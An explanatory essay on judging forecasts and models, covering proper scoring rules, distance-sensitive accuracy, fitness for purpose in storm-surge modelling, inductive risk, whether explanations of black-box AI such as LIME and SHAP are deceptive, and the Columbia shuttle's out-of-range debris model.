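The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, lack this property. Suppose an engineer is 70 per cent sure that a bridge will hold, and is scored on that claim alone. Lower scores are better. With squared errors, she expects 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she is honest and 0.30 if she says she is certain. With absolute differences, she still expects 0.30 if she says she is certain, but honesty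 raises her expected score to 0.42, which gives her a reason to hide a 30 per cent chance of collapse.

Philosophers have another reason to want propriety. If a person's beliefs implied that a different set of beliefs was more accurate, the person should apparently switch to that set without any new evidence. Graham Oddie calls such beliefs self-undermining.

The Brier score ignores how far a wrong answer is from the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who is certain that there are nine planets with someone who is certain that there are nine billion. There are eight, so both get the same Brier score of 2.

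### Kepler, Copernicus and extensionality

The philosopher James Joyce defended ignoring distance in this way in 1998, as part of an argument that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. His principle of extensionality holds that the accuracy of a person's beliefs depends only on which propositions are true and how strongly the person believes each proposition.

Joyce considered an objection. Suppose Copernicus was exactly as confident that the Earth's orbit is a circle as Kepler was that it is an ellipse. Both were wrong, since the Moon and the other planets pull the Earth slightly off any ellipse, but Kepler was closer to the truth. Joyce answered that Kepler's advantage lay in his other beliefs. Someone who believes in the ellipse will also believe many more truths, such as that the Earth's average distance from the Sun differs between seasons. If we score all of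 their beliefs, Kepler should therefore score better, even without a measure of how far each belief is from the truth.

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie (2019) tested Joyce's reply on a weather example with two facts, heat and rain. There are four possible states and fifteen different claims, leaving out contradictions. The truth is "hot and rainy". A forecaster who is certain of "hot and dry" is wrong about eight of the fifteen claims. A forecaster who is certain of "cold and dry" is also wrong about eight, because her second error makes her right about some odd claims, such as "it is hot if and only if it is rainy". If the claims are weighted equally, both forecasters get an error score of 8/15. Joyce's reply fails here for the same reason that counting consequences failed as a measure of truthlikeness.

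Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had already suggested fixing this by giving some claims more weight than others. If only "hot", "rainy" and their negations count, certainty of "hot and dry" scores ½ and certainty of "cold and dry" scores 1, which is the right order. The score also stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on which state turns out to be true.

### Oddie's proof

Oddie's main result is that no choice of weights works once forecasts can be uncertain. He assumes that each claim gets an error between 0 and 1, and that the total score is a weighted sum of these errors. A claim's error grows as its probability moves away from its truth value, and is the same for the claim and its negation. He then adds a principle called Weak Proximity, under which a forecaster who has spread her probability over several states should not get a worse score by moving all of it to the one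 nearest the truth.

The proof can be told with three forecasters. The weather is hot and rainy.

| Forecaster | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Ann | "hot and dry" 100% |
| Bob | "hot and dry" 50%, "cold and rainy" 50% |
| Carol | "hot and dry" 50%, "cold and dry" 50% |

"Hot and dry" is one error from the truth, and neither Bob nor Carol gives any probability to a closer state. By Weak Proximity, Ann must therefore score at least as well as both of them.

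1. On a proper score of this kind, giving a claim a probability of ½ costs less than half as much as being completely wrong about it. Someone who is undecided could report 0 instead and would expect to be completely wrong half the time, at an average cost of ½. Honesty mustn't have a worse expected score, so the cost of reporting ½ is at most ½. Oddie shows that it can't be exactly ½ either. With squared errors it is ¼.
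2. Ann is right about "hot" and completely wrong about "rainy", while Bob is half wrong about each. Two half errors cost less than one whole error, so Bob beats Ann if these claims have any weight. The same happens with claims that describe a complete state, and with their negations.
3. Ann can match Bob only if all the weight that matters goes to "it is hot if and only if it is rainy" and its negation, since both of them are completely wrong about those. (This is the claim that the weather is "minnesotan", from Miller's objection about the choice of words.)
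4. With those weights, Carol beats Ann, because she is only half wrong about whether it is minnesotan. Yet half of Carol's probability is on a state with two errors.

Oddie proves that weights that depend on the truth also fail if replacing a state with a closer one must always improve a forecast. Removing the upper limit on errors doesn't help either. The logarithmic score does this by giving an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain of a falsehood, so "nine" and "nine billion" get the same penalty. Oddie leaves open whether a score that isn't a weighted sum could succeed, but he doesn't think it likely.

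### Scoring ordered outcomes

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, accepts the proof and rejects Weak Proximity. For quantities such as the number of planets, she gives equal weight to every claim of the form "there are at most *k*" and no weight to anything else, then uses squared errors. The formula is the same as that of the ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for outcomes with a natural order:

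ranked probability score = Σ (*F_k* − *O_k*)².

*F_k* is the forecast probability that the outcome is *k* or lower. *O_k* is 1 if the outcome was *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out the highest category, "severe", because the outcome is always severe or lower.

For the harbour, this leaves two claims to score, that there will be no storm and that any storm will be at most moderate. If the storm is severe, both are false. A forecaster who was certain of "moderate" gave these claims probabilities of 0 and 1, and scores 0² + 1² = 1. A forecaster who was certain of "no storm" gave both a probability of 1, and scores 1² + 1² = 2. The table adds some less confident forecasts.

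| Forecast before a severe storm | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of "severe" | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of "moderate" | 2 | 1 |
| Certain of "no storm" | 2 | 2 |
| Half "moderate", half "severe" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half "no storm", half "severe" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score is sensitive to distance because a forecast that is nearly right gets more of the yes-or-no questions right than one that is far off. It is also proper, because it sums the squared errors on those questions, and honest answers give the best expected score on each one and therefore the best expected total.

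The squares are essential. Schoenfield describes someone whose evidence supports a 90 per cent chance of eight planets and a 10 per cent chance of one. It would be absurd to move the 10 per cent to seven merely because seven is closer to the likely answer. The problem is more serious at the harbour, where a forecaster might believe there is a 90 per cent chance of no storm and a 10 per cent chance of a severe one.

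| What the forecaster reports | Expected score with squares | Expected score with plain differences |
|---|---|---|
| The honest forecast | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 90% no storm, 10% moderate | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Certain of "no storm" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With plain differences, the forecaster expects to do best by leaving out the storm warning altogether.

### The advantage of hedging

The ranked probability score doesn't satisfy Weak Proximity. Suppose the possible outcomes are no storm, a moderate storm and a severe storm, and the moderate storm occurs. A forecaster who was certain of "no storm" scores 1, and one who gave probability 0.5 to each of "no storm" and "severe" gets a better score of 0.5. Both put all their probability one step from the truth, so Weak Proximity requires the certain forecaster to do at least as well.

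Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that it is reasonable to prefer the hedged forecast, because the certain forecaster has committed too heavily to one falsehood. In his view, closeness to the truth is only part of accuracy. Schoenfield agrees and adds a practical argument. If a person may have to bet on a false claim, and all odds are equally likely, a belief of strength *x* in that claim loses *x*²/2 on average. Full belief in one falsehood therefore loses ½, while half belief in each of two loses only ¼ in total.

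This seems right for the harbour, where someone who thinks a severe storm is possible will at least check the moorings. But the advantage of hedging can also outweigh closeness in cases where it shouldn't, as Schoenfield admits. In a simplified version of her example, there could be one to five planets, and the answer is three. One forecaster gives 90 per cent to one planet and 10 per cent to two. Another gives 90 per cent to one planet and 10 per cent to five. The first forecast is closer, but its ranked score is worse (1.81 against 1.64, where lower is better) because the first forecaster was certain that there were fewer than three planets.

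Schoenfield shows that scoring by plain differences avoids this result, but such a score is not proper. She gives a weaker guarantee for the squared score, which is that the closer of two forecasts scores better if both give the truth the same probability and spread their errors equally evenly over the chosen claims. Any proper score of this kind rewards some hedging.

### Other ways around the proof

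Schoenfield's results cover only certain kinds of distance. In *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, McCutcheon proved that a strictly proper score sensitive to distance exists for any finite set of possibilities. His method merges two outcomes into one, applies the logarithmic score to the shorter list, and repeats this for every pair, giving more weight to pairs that are close together. If a severe storm arrives, a forecast of "80 per cent moderate, 20 per cent severe" gets no penalty when those two outcomes are merged. With McCutcheon's example weights, its total penalty is 1.34, compared with 1.61 for "80 per cent no storm, 20 per cent severe". The result applies only to forecasts that give the truth some probability. Certainty of nine planets and certainty of nine billion both still get an infinite penalty, and McCutcheon leaves open whether a score with an upper limit could also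 be strictly proper and sensitive to distance.

Mărginean tries to block the proof by scoring only propositions that exclude one another, such as the four complete weather states, so "hot" and "rainy" can't both appear. This removes the claims that Oddie needs for his contradiction. It also rules out the ranked probability score, which uses overlapping propositions such as "no storm" and "at most moderate". Only the weights can then account for distance from the truth, and Mărginean sets them after the truth is known. In his solution for the two-fact weather, the two near misses have no weight, so only the true state and its opposite count.

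Oddie had already warned that weights which depend on the truth may not keep a score proper, and these weights don't. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 per cent to "hot and rainy", 30 per cent to "hot and dry" and 10 per cent to "cold and rainy". If the true state and its opposite always share the weight equally, her expected score is 0.168 when she reports these probabilities honestly, but improves to 0.155 when she reports 70, 30 and 0. Dividing the weight differently doesn't remove the advantage, so she too has a reason to leave out a real possibility.

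### Choosing what to score

All these scores depend on someone's choice of claims or distances. In Schoenfield's example, a party host putting out chairs needs to know whether at most fifteen people will come, but a host planning a game for pairs needs to know whether the number will be even. For the second host, a forecast of thirteen is closer to fifteen than a forecast of fourteen is. In a similar example from Mărginean, a house contains 90 legs and everyone in it has two. A guess of 94 then seems better than a guess of 91, which can't be right because it is odd.

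Dunn thinks that the interests of the forecaster, or of the person doing the scoring, should determine the weights. In one of his examples, it will be both rainy and windy, and a forecaster moves probability from "neither" to "only rain" and "only wind". Her probabilities for rain and for wind each rise from 0.4 to about 0.57. Her forecast has improved unless what matters most is whether rain and wind come together, in which case it has got worse. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, likewise concludes that the right way to score a forecast depends heavily on context.

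The choice of score can decide which of two forecasters looks better. Before a severe storm, one says "60 per cent no storm, 40 per cent severe" and the other says "70 per cent moderate, 30 per cent severe". Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster does better on the Brier score (0.72 against 0.98) and the second does better on the ranked score (0.49 against 0.72), which takes account of the distance between categories. But the first forecast is more useful to a harbour master who closes the port whenever the chance of a severe storm reaches 35 per cent, and who would have left it open on the second.

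He could correct this by giving more weight to the question of whether the storm will be severe. Any weight above about 2.8 puts the first forecaster ahead again, and the score stays proper if he sets the weight in advance. But the extra weight, like the crane operator's, penalizes a missed severe storm exactly as much as a false alarm about one.

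## Judging a storm-surge model by its purpose

The harbour master has so far chosen a score first and then checked which forecaster does better on it. He could instead start by writing down what he needs a forecast for, and then check whether the forecast meets that need.

In 2020 the philosopher Wendy Parker worked out this approach for scientific models in general. She prefers to test the narrower claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues had warned in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a simulation of nature, and that a good fit with observations only partly supports it. Parker thinks even talk of partial support can mislead. She sees little sense in gathering evidence that a model is true when its makers know it is false, and people who think they have "confirmed" a model may go on to trust results that its simplifications have made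 unreliable.

One of her examples is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the water at certain places will pass set hazard levels within 48 hours, which doesn't require knowing its exact height.

### One success and a reliable model

Parker defines adequacy in two ways:

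- A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a type of use if, on occasions of that type, using it is very likely to achieve the purpose.

If the surge model correctly predicts that one hurricane will leave a harbour below the hazard level, it was adequate in that instance, even if two large errors happened to cancel. Anyone choosing a model before the hurricane season needs one that is reliably adequate for a type of use. Success across many storms is unlikely to be luck, so a reliable model presumably has features that help it succeed. The type of use has to be specific. Here it covers trained forecasters who follow their usual procedure, with working computers and a climate like today's.

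The purpose also needs careful wording. Suppose the water passes the hazard level in only 3 of every 100 forecasts. A program that always prints "no hazard" would be right 97 per cent of the time but useless, because it would never warn of a dangerous surge. Parker says evaluators must first work out what would count as achieving the purpose. Here, they should probably require the model to catch nearly all dangerous surges without raising too many false alarms.

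Her graded notion is fitness for purpose. Some purposes can be achieved to different degrees, so the evaluator ranks the achievements from the minimum acceptable to the best anyone hopes for. A model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher achievement. In the following invented example, a longer warning is a higher achievement and "very likely" means at least 95 per cent.

| Length of warning | Model A is right | Model B is right |
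|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 99% | 96% |
| 24 hours | 98% | 96% |
| 48 hours | 91% | 95% |

Model B is fitter than model A because it is adequate for 48 hours and A for only 24, although A has a slightly higher average (96.0 against 95.7 per cent). Fitness doesn't depend on how far a model exceeds the requirement at each step. It also only ranks the models, so it doesn't show how much fitter B is.

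### When the more accurate model is less adequate

According to Parker, an adequate model has to suit five things together: the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. A delicate physical model may fail because the building vibrates, and very accurate equations may explain nothing because their users can't find the important part.

A model can also fail because one of its idealizations amplifies errors in the starting data. Suppose a detailed surge model has a fine map of the coast but leaves out friction on the seabed. With perfect starting data its error is at most 0.1 metres, but any error in the starting water level doubles by the time the water reaches the shore. A coarser model includes friction. Its own error is up to 0.3 metres, but it halves errors in the starting level. If the starting level is wrong by *e* metres, the largest errors are:

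- detailed model: 0.1 + 2*e*
- coarse model: 0.3 + 0.5*e*

If the tide gauges are wrong by 0.3 metres, the detailed model can be out by 0.70 metres and the coarse one by 0.45. Forecasters who can tolerate an error of half a metre should then use the coarse model. If the gauges are wrong by only 0.1 metres, both models are good enough and the detailed one is slightly better.

Errors inside a model can also cancel. The height of a surge is roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed times a drag factor, which measures how strongly the wind pulls on the water. If a model's wind is 10 per cent too strong and its drag 17 per cent too weak, its surge is 1.1² × 0.83, or about 1.00 times the correct height. Correcting only the drag would make the forecast 21 per cent too high. Engineers often test parts separately, for example by requiring each result to be within 5 per cent of observations.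 Parker points out that a part can fail such a test even when the model as a whole is adequate.

Parker's real example is a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of the century, which Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated in 2014. It had to run fast enough to try many policies within a five-year planning programme, and it helped that local people and officials could understand and adapt it. The evaluators couldn't test it directly, because at most one of its climate scenarios will happen. They checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the point where serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. They judged the model adequate after answering yes to a series of such questions, but Parker notes that they didn't explain why those answers were enough.

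### Objections to judging models by purpose

Joel Katzav objects that evaluators often can't establish whether a model is adequate for its purpose. Nobody can wait until 2100 to learn whether a climate model was accurate to within a stated margin. He would ask only whether its results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that showing real possibilities is also a purpose, just an easier one. This is a fair answer, but the easier purpose may not be the one people need. A mayor can't decide whether to evacuate tonight just from a model showing that a four-metre surge is possible.

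Another objection is that scientists sometimes want an accurate picture for its own sake. Parker says that this too can be a purpose.

Critics might also object that Parker's view counts good models as inadequate because of other people's mistakes. The detailed surge model didn't cause the errors in the tide gauges. Parker answers that the model is inadequate only when used with those gauges, and that forecasters who accept her view can still replace the gauges instead of the model. Until they do, they still need to know which model to use.

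The last objection is that judging models by their purpose makes accuracy seem no more important than convenience, even though faster computers will eventually remove the practical obstacles. Parker agrees that accurate models are often desirable. But today a model that finishes its calculation after the hurricane has passed is as useless as one that predicts the hurricane wrongly, and people may always have a limited ability to understand complicated models.

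### How much evidence is enough?

Parker doesn't say how likely "very likely" is. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he said, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. We should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

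Carl Hempel called the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk. He thought values could help set the rule for accepting a hypothesis but were never evidence for the hypothesis itself.

A simple calculation shows how the standard rises. Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous surge, *L* the loss if it comes without a warning, and *C* the cost of a needless warning. If we ignore other costs, a warning is worthwhile when

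*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The harbour master's rule of closing the port when the chance of a severe storm reaches 35 per cent makes sense if missing a storm is about 1.9 times as bad for him as closing needlessly. If missing a surge would be 19 times as bad for a town as evacuating needlessly, the town should evacuate when the chance of a surge reaches 5 per cent. It should therefore be 95 per cent sure of safety before telling people to stay.

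The model also needs more testing. If it caught only 95 per cent of dangerous surges, it would have slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row. A run of 59 without a miss is therefore fairly good evidence that it catches more than 95 per cent. Equally good evidence that it catches more than 99 per cent would require a run of 299. No single harbour has that many dangerous surges, so forecasters have to use old storms and other coasts, and judge how similar those are.

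Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to decisions that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis. In one of her cases, pathologists had to decide whether borderline changes in the livers of rats exposed to dioxin were tumours. In surge modelling, somebody may have to decide whether an extreme reading from an old hurricane was a real surge or a broken gauge. Future surges will look more dangerous if the reading is kept than if it is thrown out.

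The usual objection is that this lets values into science, which should report the facts whatever anyone wants them to be. Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by arguing that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The surge forecasters could give a 30 per cent chance of flooding, and the mayor could decide what to do. Rudner had already argued that "the probability is 30 per cent" is itself a hypothesis that somebody has to accept. Douglas's example strengthens this argument, because the forecasters have to keep or discard the odd reading before they can calculate any probability.

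Douglas also argued that values may affect how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. On her view, forecasters may demand strong evidence before giving the all-clear because people could drown, but they must not lower the forecast to spare hotels the harm of an evacuation.

*Inductive Risk*, a critique of the whole argument, separates two claims in it. The first is that science's own standards can only set the threshold arbitrarily, and the second is that values from outside science may legitimately set it. The paper rejects the first because, in its view, the argument shows only that scientific knowledge is fallible, and fallible science can still be free of values. This may be right for a physicist who can leave a question open and collect more data, but the hurricane centre has to decide by a deadline whether to issue a warning.

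Keeping the forecast separate from the decision, where possible, still helps prevent a safety margin from being added twice. If the forecasters add half a metre to be safe without saying so, and the mayor adds another half metre for the same reason, the town may evacuate for a surge that neither of them thinks is dangerous. The forecasters can avoid this by publishing both their best estimate and any margin they have added.

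### Passing or failing

Elliot Temple, who developed Critical Fallibilism from Popper's ideas, opposes grading models. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, he judges an idea only by whether it succeeds or fails at a purpose in a context. Going to a burger restaurant succeeds as a way to get lunch but fails as a way to get a gluten-free lunch. Many good points can't prove that an idea will succeed, but one error can show that it fails, as a single engine fault can bring down an otherwise excellent aeroplane. *Verisimilitude*, an entry in an unofficial dictionary of his philosophy, lists truthlikeness among the degrees of goodness that the philosophy rejects.

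Like Parker, Temple ties the verdict on a model to a purpose and a context. But Temple also opposes compensatory scores, totals in which many small successes can make up for one grave error. Suppose a port authority gives accuracy 40 per cent of the marks and gives speed, coverage and ease of use 20 per cent each. A surge model that scores 30 out of 100 for accuracy and 100 for everything else gets 72. A model that scores 70 for everything gets 70. If a model needs at least 60 for accuracy to give usable warnings, the authority would choose the first model even though its warnings are unusable.

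Raising the weight for accuracy would fix this example but not the general problem. In *Critical Fallibilism and Theory of Constraints in One*, Temple considers a concrete wall that is much stronger than it needs to be. Making it a little stronger does no good, which suggests a low weight for strength. But if the wall became weak enough to collapse, strength would matter more than anything else, so no single weight fits both cases. Temple therefore looks for breakpoints, the values at which a difference in quantity becomes a difference between success and failure. If forecasters have an hour, a surge model that takes ten minutes to run and one that takes twenty both pass.

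A margin of safety then becomes part of the requirement instead of something that earns extra marks. *Margin of Error*, another entry in the dictionary, describes one margin around the breakpoint and another around the measurement. Suppose a sea wall is 3.0 metres high, but waves make the level at which water comes over it uncertain by 0.1 metres, and the surge model can be wrong by 0.5 metres. The two margins add up to 0.6 metres:

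- a forecast below 2.4 metres passes, and 1.0 metre is no better a pass than 2.0 metres;
- a forecast above 3.6 metres fails;
- anything in between is a close call.

For close calls, the dictionary advises finding an option that isn't close, measuring more precisely, or giving up a project that would barely work. This is sensible for someone designing a sea wall. But for people behind the wall with a hurricane two days away, giving up the project means evacuating, so a close call has to count as a fail.

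The width of the margin is still a matter of degree. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, the water will rise more than 0.5 metres above the forecast about once in 44 times. With a margin of 0.75 metres, this falls to about once in 740. Whether the wider margin is worth the extra evacuations depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as Rudner argued. Temple accepts similar reasoning for factories, where he recommends comparing the cost of spare capacity with the production it protects. The consequences of mistakes therefore do affect the verdict, through the choice of margin.

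A single pass mark can also hide differences that matter. Water ten centimetres above the wall and water two metres above it both count as flooding, but only the second is likely to reach people's bedrooms. Temple can add more breakpoints, such as the levels of the ground floor and the beds, and he accepts that for some goals a partial success is better than none. With enough breakpoints, his method gives much the same ranking as Parker's fitness. His main addition is the hard limit, a requirement that success elsewhere cannot offset.

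One commenter on Temple's post about decisive criticisms objected that a contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong, so we have to weigh the evidence anyway. Temple answered that a decisive criticism only has to settle a question on present knowledge, as when a buyer who needs four bedrooms rejects a house with three. This works for bedrooms, which are easy to count, but when a tide gauge contradicts the surge model, the gauge may be broken, and the forecasters have to judge which is more reliable. Another reader, commenting on *Multi Factor Decision Making Math*, thought that pass-or-fail grades would lead people to mediocre projects with no serious faults and no great strengths. That is a drawback for someone choosing a charity or a career, but it matters less for a surge model, because most of what a town wants from one is that it has no serious faults.

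### When is a false explanation deceptive?

There is the same disagreement in AI about whether one kind of falsehood should rule out a model. Many trained networks, often called opaque or black boxes, are too complicated for a person to follow. To explain their decisions, developers often build a second, simpler model. A popular method called LIME fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one decision. Another, SHAP, uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the inputs.

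The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", because if an explanation agreed with the original model in every case, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and someone who relies on it can't tell where. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended replacing black boxes with models that people can understand directly.

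The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replied that falsehood alone can't be the problem, because good science contains many falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Physicists can add the interactions back one term at a time, and at low pressure and high temperature the extra terms hardly change the result. She contrasts this with a nitrogen pollution model by the Dutch health institute, RIVM. To save computing, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption.

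Her test for telling a good idealization from a deceptive one has four stages:

1. Purpose: decide what the explanation is for.
2. Practice: choose a way of idealizing that suits the purpose, and justify it.
3. Ideals and rules: state what the idealization must preserve, and turn this into a test.
4. Presentation: check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits.

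An explanation has to pass every stage, and the stages have to fit together. For the second stage, Sullivan tries out minimalist idealization, which allows distortions only of things that make no difference to the result. The gas law passes at low pressure. For AI she suggests several possible rules, where *b* is the black box and *e* the explanation:

- Map: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*.
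- Elimination: *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is the full set of inputs and *Y* is any group of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- Probability: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold.

Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and the explanation gives debt as the reason and treats the applicant's postcode as irrelevant. Under the elimination rule, the bank removes the postcode and runs the network again. If the network now approves the loan, the explanation has left out something that made a difference. The test is hard to run because developers usually have to replace the missing input with another value, and the result may depend on the value they choose.

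Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP fail on current evidence. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. In another experiment, Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations both hid the most important input. She thinks the probability rule may be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but not for an applicant who wants the actual reason for a refusal.

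Whether an explanation is acceptable or deceptive can also depend on its purpose. If an applicant asks what she could do to get the loan, "pay off some debt" may be good advice even if the network refused her mainly because of her sex, which she can't change. If she asks why the bank refused her, the same answer would conceal the discrimination. Sullivan accepts such an explanation only if the bank presents it as advice.

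As one remedy, she suggests using several methods together, since attacks designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP. But developers would need a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and earlier research found that giving people several explanations can confuse them.

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* extends the argument to black-box models. One network that detects melanoma uses photographs resized to 299 by 299 pixels, which look less like the patient's skin than the originals. In her view, this loss of resemblance alone doesn't prevent us from learning something true about melanoma from the network, as long as we know how to translate its results back into claims about skin.

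A bank that followed Sullivan's test today would have little reason to trust LIME or SHAP to answer an applicant's question, so she and Rudin are closer in practice than in principle. Rudin's argument still works against the map rule, because an explanation that satisfied the rule could replace the black box. It doesn't work against elimination, because the bank can check that for one decision at a time, and a short explanation could pass without reproducing the whole network. In 2024, Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tried this.

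## The Columbia debris model and NASA's credibility scale

A model that is adequate for one use may be untested for another that looks similar. This happened in January 2003 with Crater, a formula for estimating how deeply debris would dig into the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how a piece of insulating foam broke away from the shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered through the damaged front edge of the wing and melted the aluminium inside. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

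### What Crater was built for

On the weekend after the launch, Boeing analysts used film of the strike to make two estimates of the foam's size: 20 by 20 by 2 inches, and 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They put its speed at about 750 feet per second. These estimates later proved remarkably accurate, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The analysts then used Crater to work out what such a piece would do to the tiles. The formula is

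p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here *p* is the depth of the hole. *L*, *d* and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of its speed directed straight at the tile, and *V** is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 comes from experiments.

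Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985. They checked it by firing or dropping pieces of ice and foam of up to 3 cubic inches onto single tiles. Nobody tested larger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

The Board estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times the largest test piece. The larger of Boeing's two estimates made it 640 times. Yet most of the numbers that went into the formula looked normal:

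| Input | Range in which Crater applied | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

The diameter was the only input out of range, and it exceeded the range by a factor of three. But tripling the diameter of a piece of debris makes its volume 27 times larger if its shape stays the same. With the other inputs unchanged, Crater predicts a hole three times as deep, and nobody had checked whether a real tile behaves that way.

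### Why the engineers discounted the warning

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to extreme heat during re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted deeper holes than the pieces made in the tests with small pieces. The formula also did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the outer part. They therefore assumed that the foam had not gone all the way through.

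Engineers had classified Crater as a conservative tool, meaning that its errors made a situation look more dangerous than it was. Conservative errors are usually safer, but someone who knows about one will be tempted to subtract it, which is safe only if they know how large it is. The tests had measured Crater's error only for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. For a piece 400 times larger, the error could have been bigger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

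A formula that is conservative for small debris, because it overestimates the damage, can underestimate the damage from large debris. As an invented example, suppose a formula predicts that a hole's depth is half the debris's diameter, while the true depth is 0.2 times the square of the diameter.

| Diameter (inches) | Predicted depth (inches) | True depth (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
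| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7.2 |

The formula would be conservative in every test with debris of up to 2 inches. Above 2.5 inches it predicts too shallow a hole, and at 6 inches the true hole is more than twice as deep as predicted. It isn't known whether Crater behaved like this, but the small tests couldn't rule it out.

The dense layer was a better reason for doubting the prediction, because it is a real feature of the tiles. But the engineers still had to assume that it would stop the foam. On 26 January, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, reported a further calculation that predicted no burn-through near the landing gear door. The calculation started from a gouge 30 inches long that reached down to the dense layer, so it also assumed that the layer would stop the foam.

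### The front edge of the wing

The foam hit the front edge of the wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon instead of tiles, so the accident doesn't show how large Crater's error was for tiles.

For the panels, the engineers used a similar formula, which others had calibrated in 1984 with a cylinder of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. It predicted that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. On one possible path, the foam would hit a panel at 21 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did any other analysis of the panels.

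Ice is about 24 times as dense as this foam, but the foam had about 530 times the volume of the ice cylinder, so it weighed about 22 times as much. Weight alone doesn't determine the damage, because foam is softer and spreads the force of the impact. But with such a difference in weight, the foam's lower density was not enough to make it harmless.

To test this directly, investigators fired a 1.6-pound block of foam at a panel at 768 feet per second in June 2003. It left a 3-inch crack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foam Test Shows Impact Doomed Columbia* (2003). In a second test in July, a block of about the same weight made a hole 16 inches square. The damage surprised the testers, according to aviation journalist Warwick.

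### How the uncertainty got lost

On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to Don McCormack, a manager in the mission's evaluation room. They stressed that they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit, and that the foam was far larger than anything in Crater's database. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

An hour later, McCormack summarized this for the mission's senior managers. He called Crater "their official evaluation tool" and said the analysis indicated no burn-through. He said the foam's size, angle and point of impact were very uncertain, but he didn't mention that Crater was being used far outside its tested range. The managers concluded that the damage would require only some repairs after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that nobody at the meeting asked a technical question.

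"The analysis did not show a danger" had in effect become "the analysis showed that there was no danger". If a mistake could kill seven people, the second claim needs much stronger evidence than the first, for the reason Rudner gave about poisonous drugs. The engineers had tried to get that evidence by asking for pictures of the wing in orbit, but they had to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which was hard without knowing how bad the damage was.

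### Measuring a model's error

Where engineers have test results, they don't have to guess at a model's error. One way to measure it is in ASME V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. It starts with the difference between the simulation's result, *S*, and the measured value, *D*:

E = S − D.

This difference is not yet the error of the model. The computer solves the equations only approximately, the inputs may be slightly wrong, and so may the measurement. If *T* is the true value and each δ is the error from one source, then

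S = T + δ_model + δ_num + δ_input

D = T + δ_D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E = δ_model + (δ_num + δ_input − δ_D).

Engineers don't know the three errors in brackets, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

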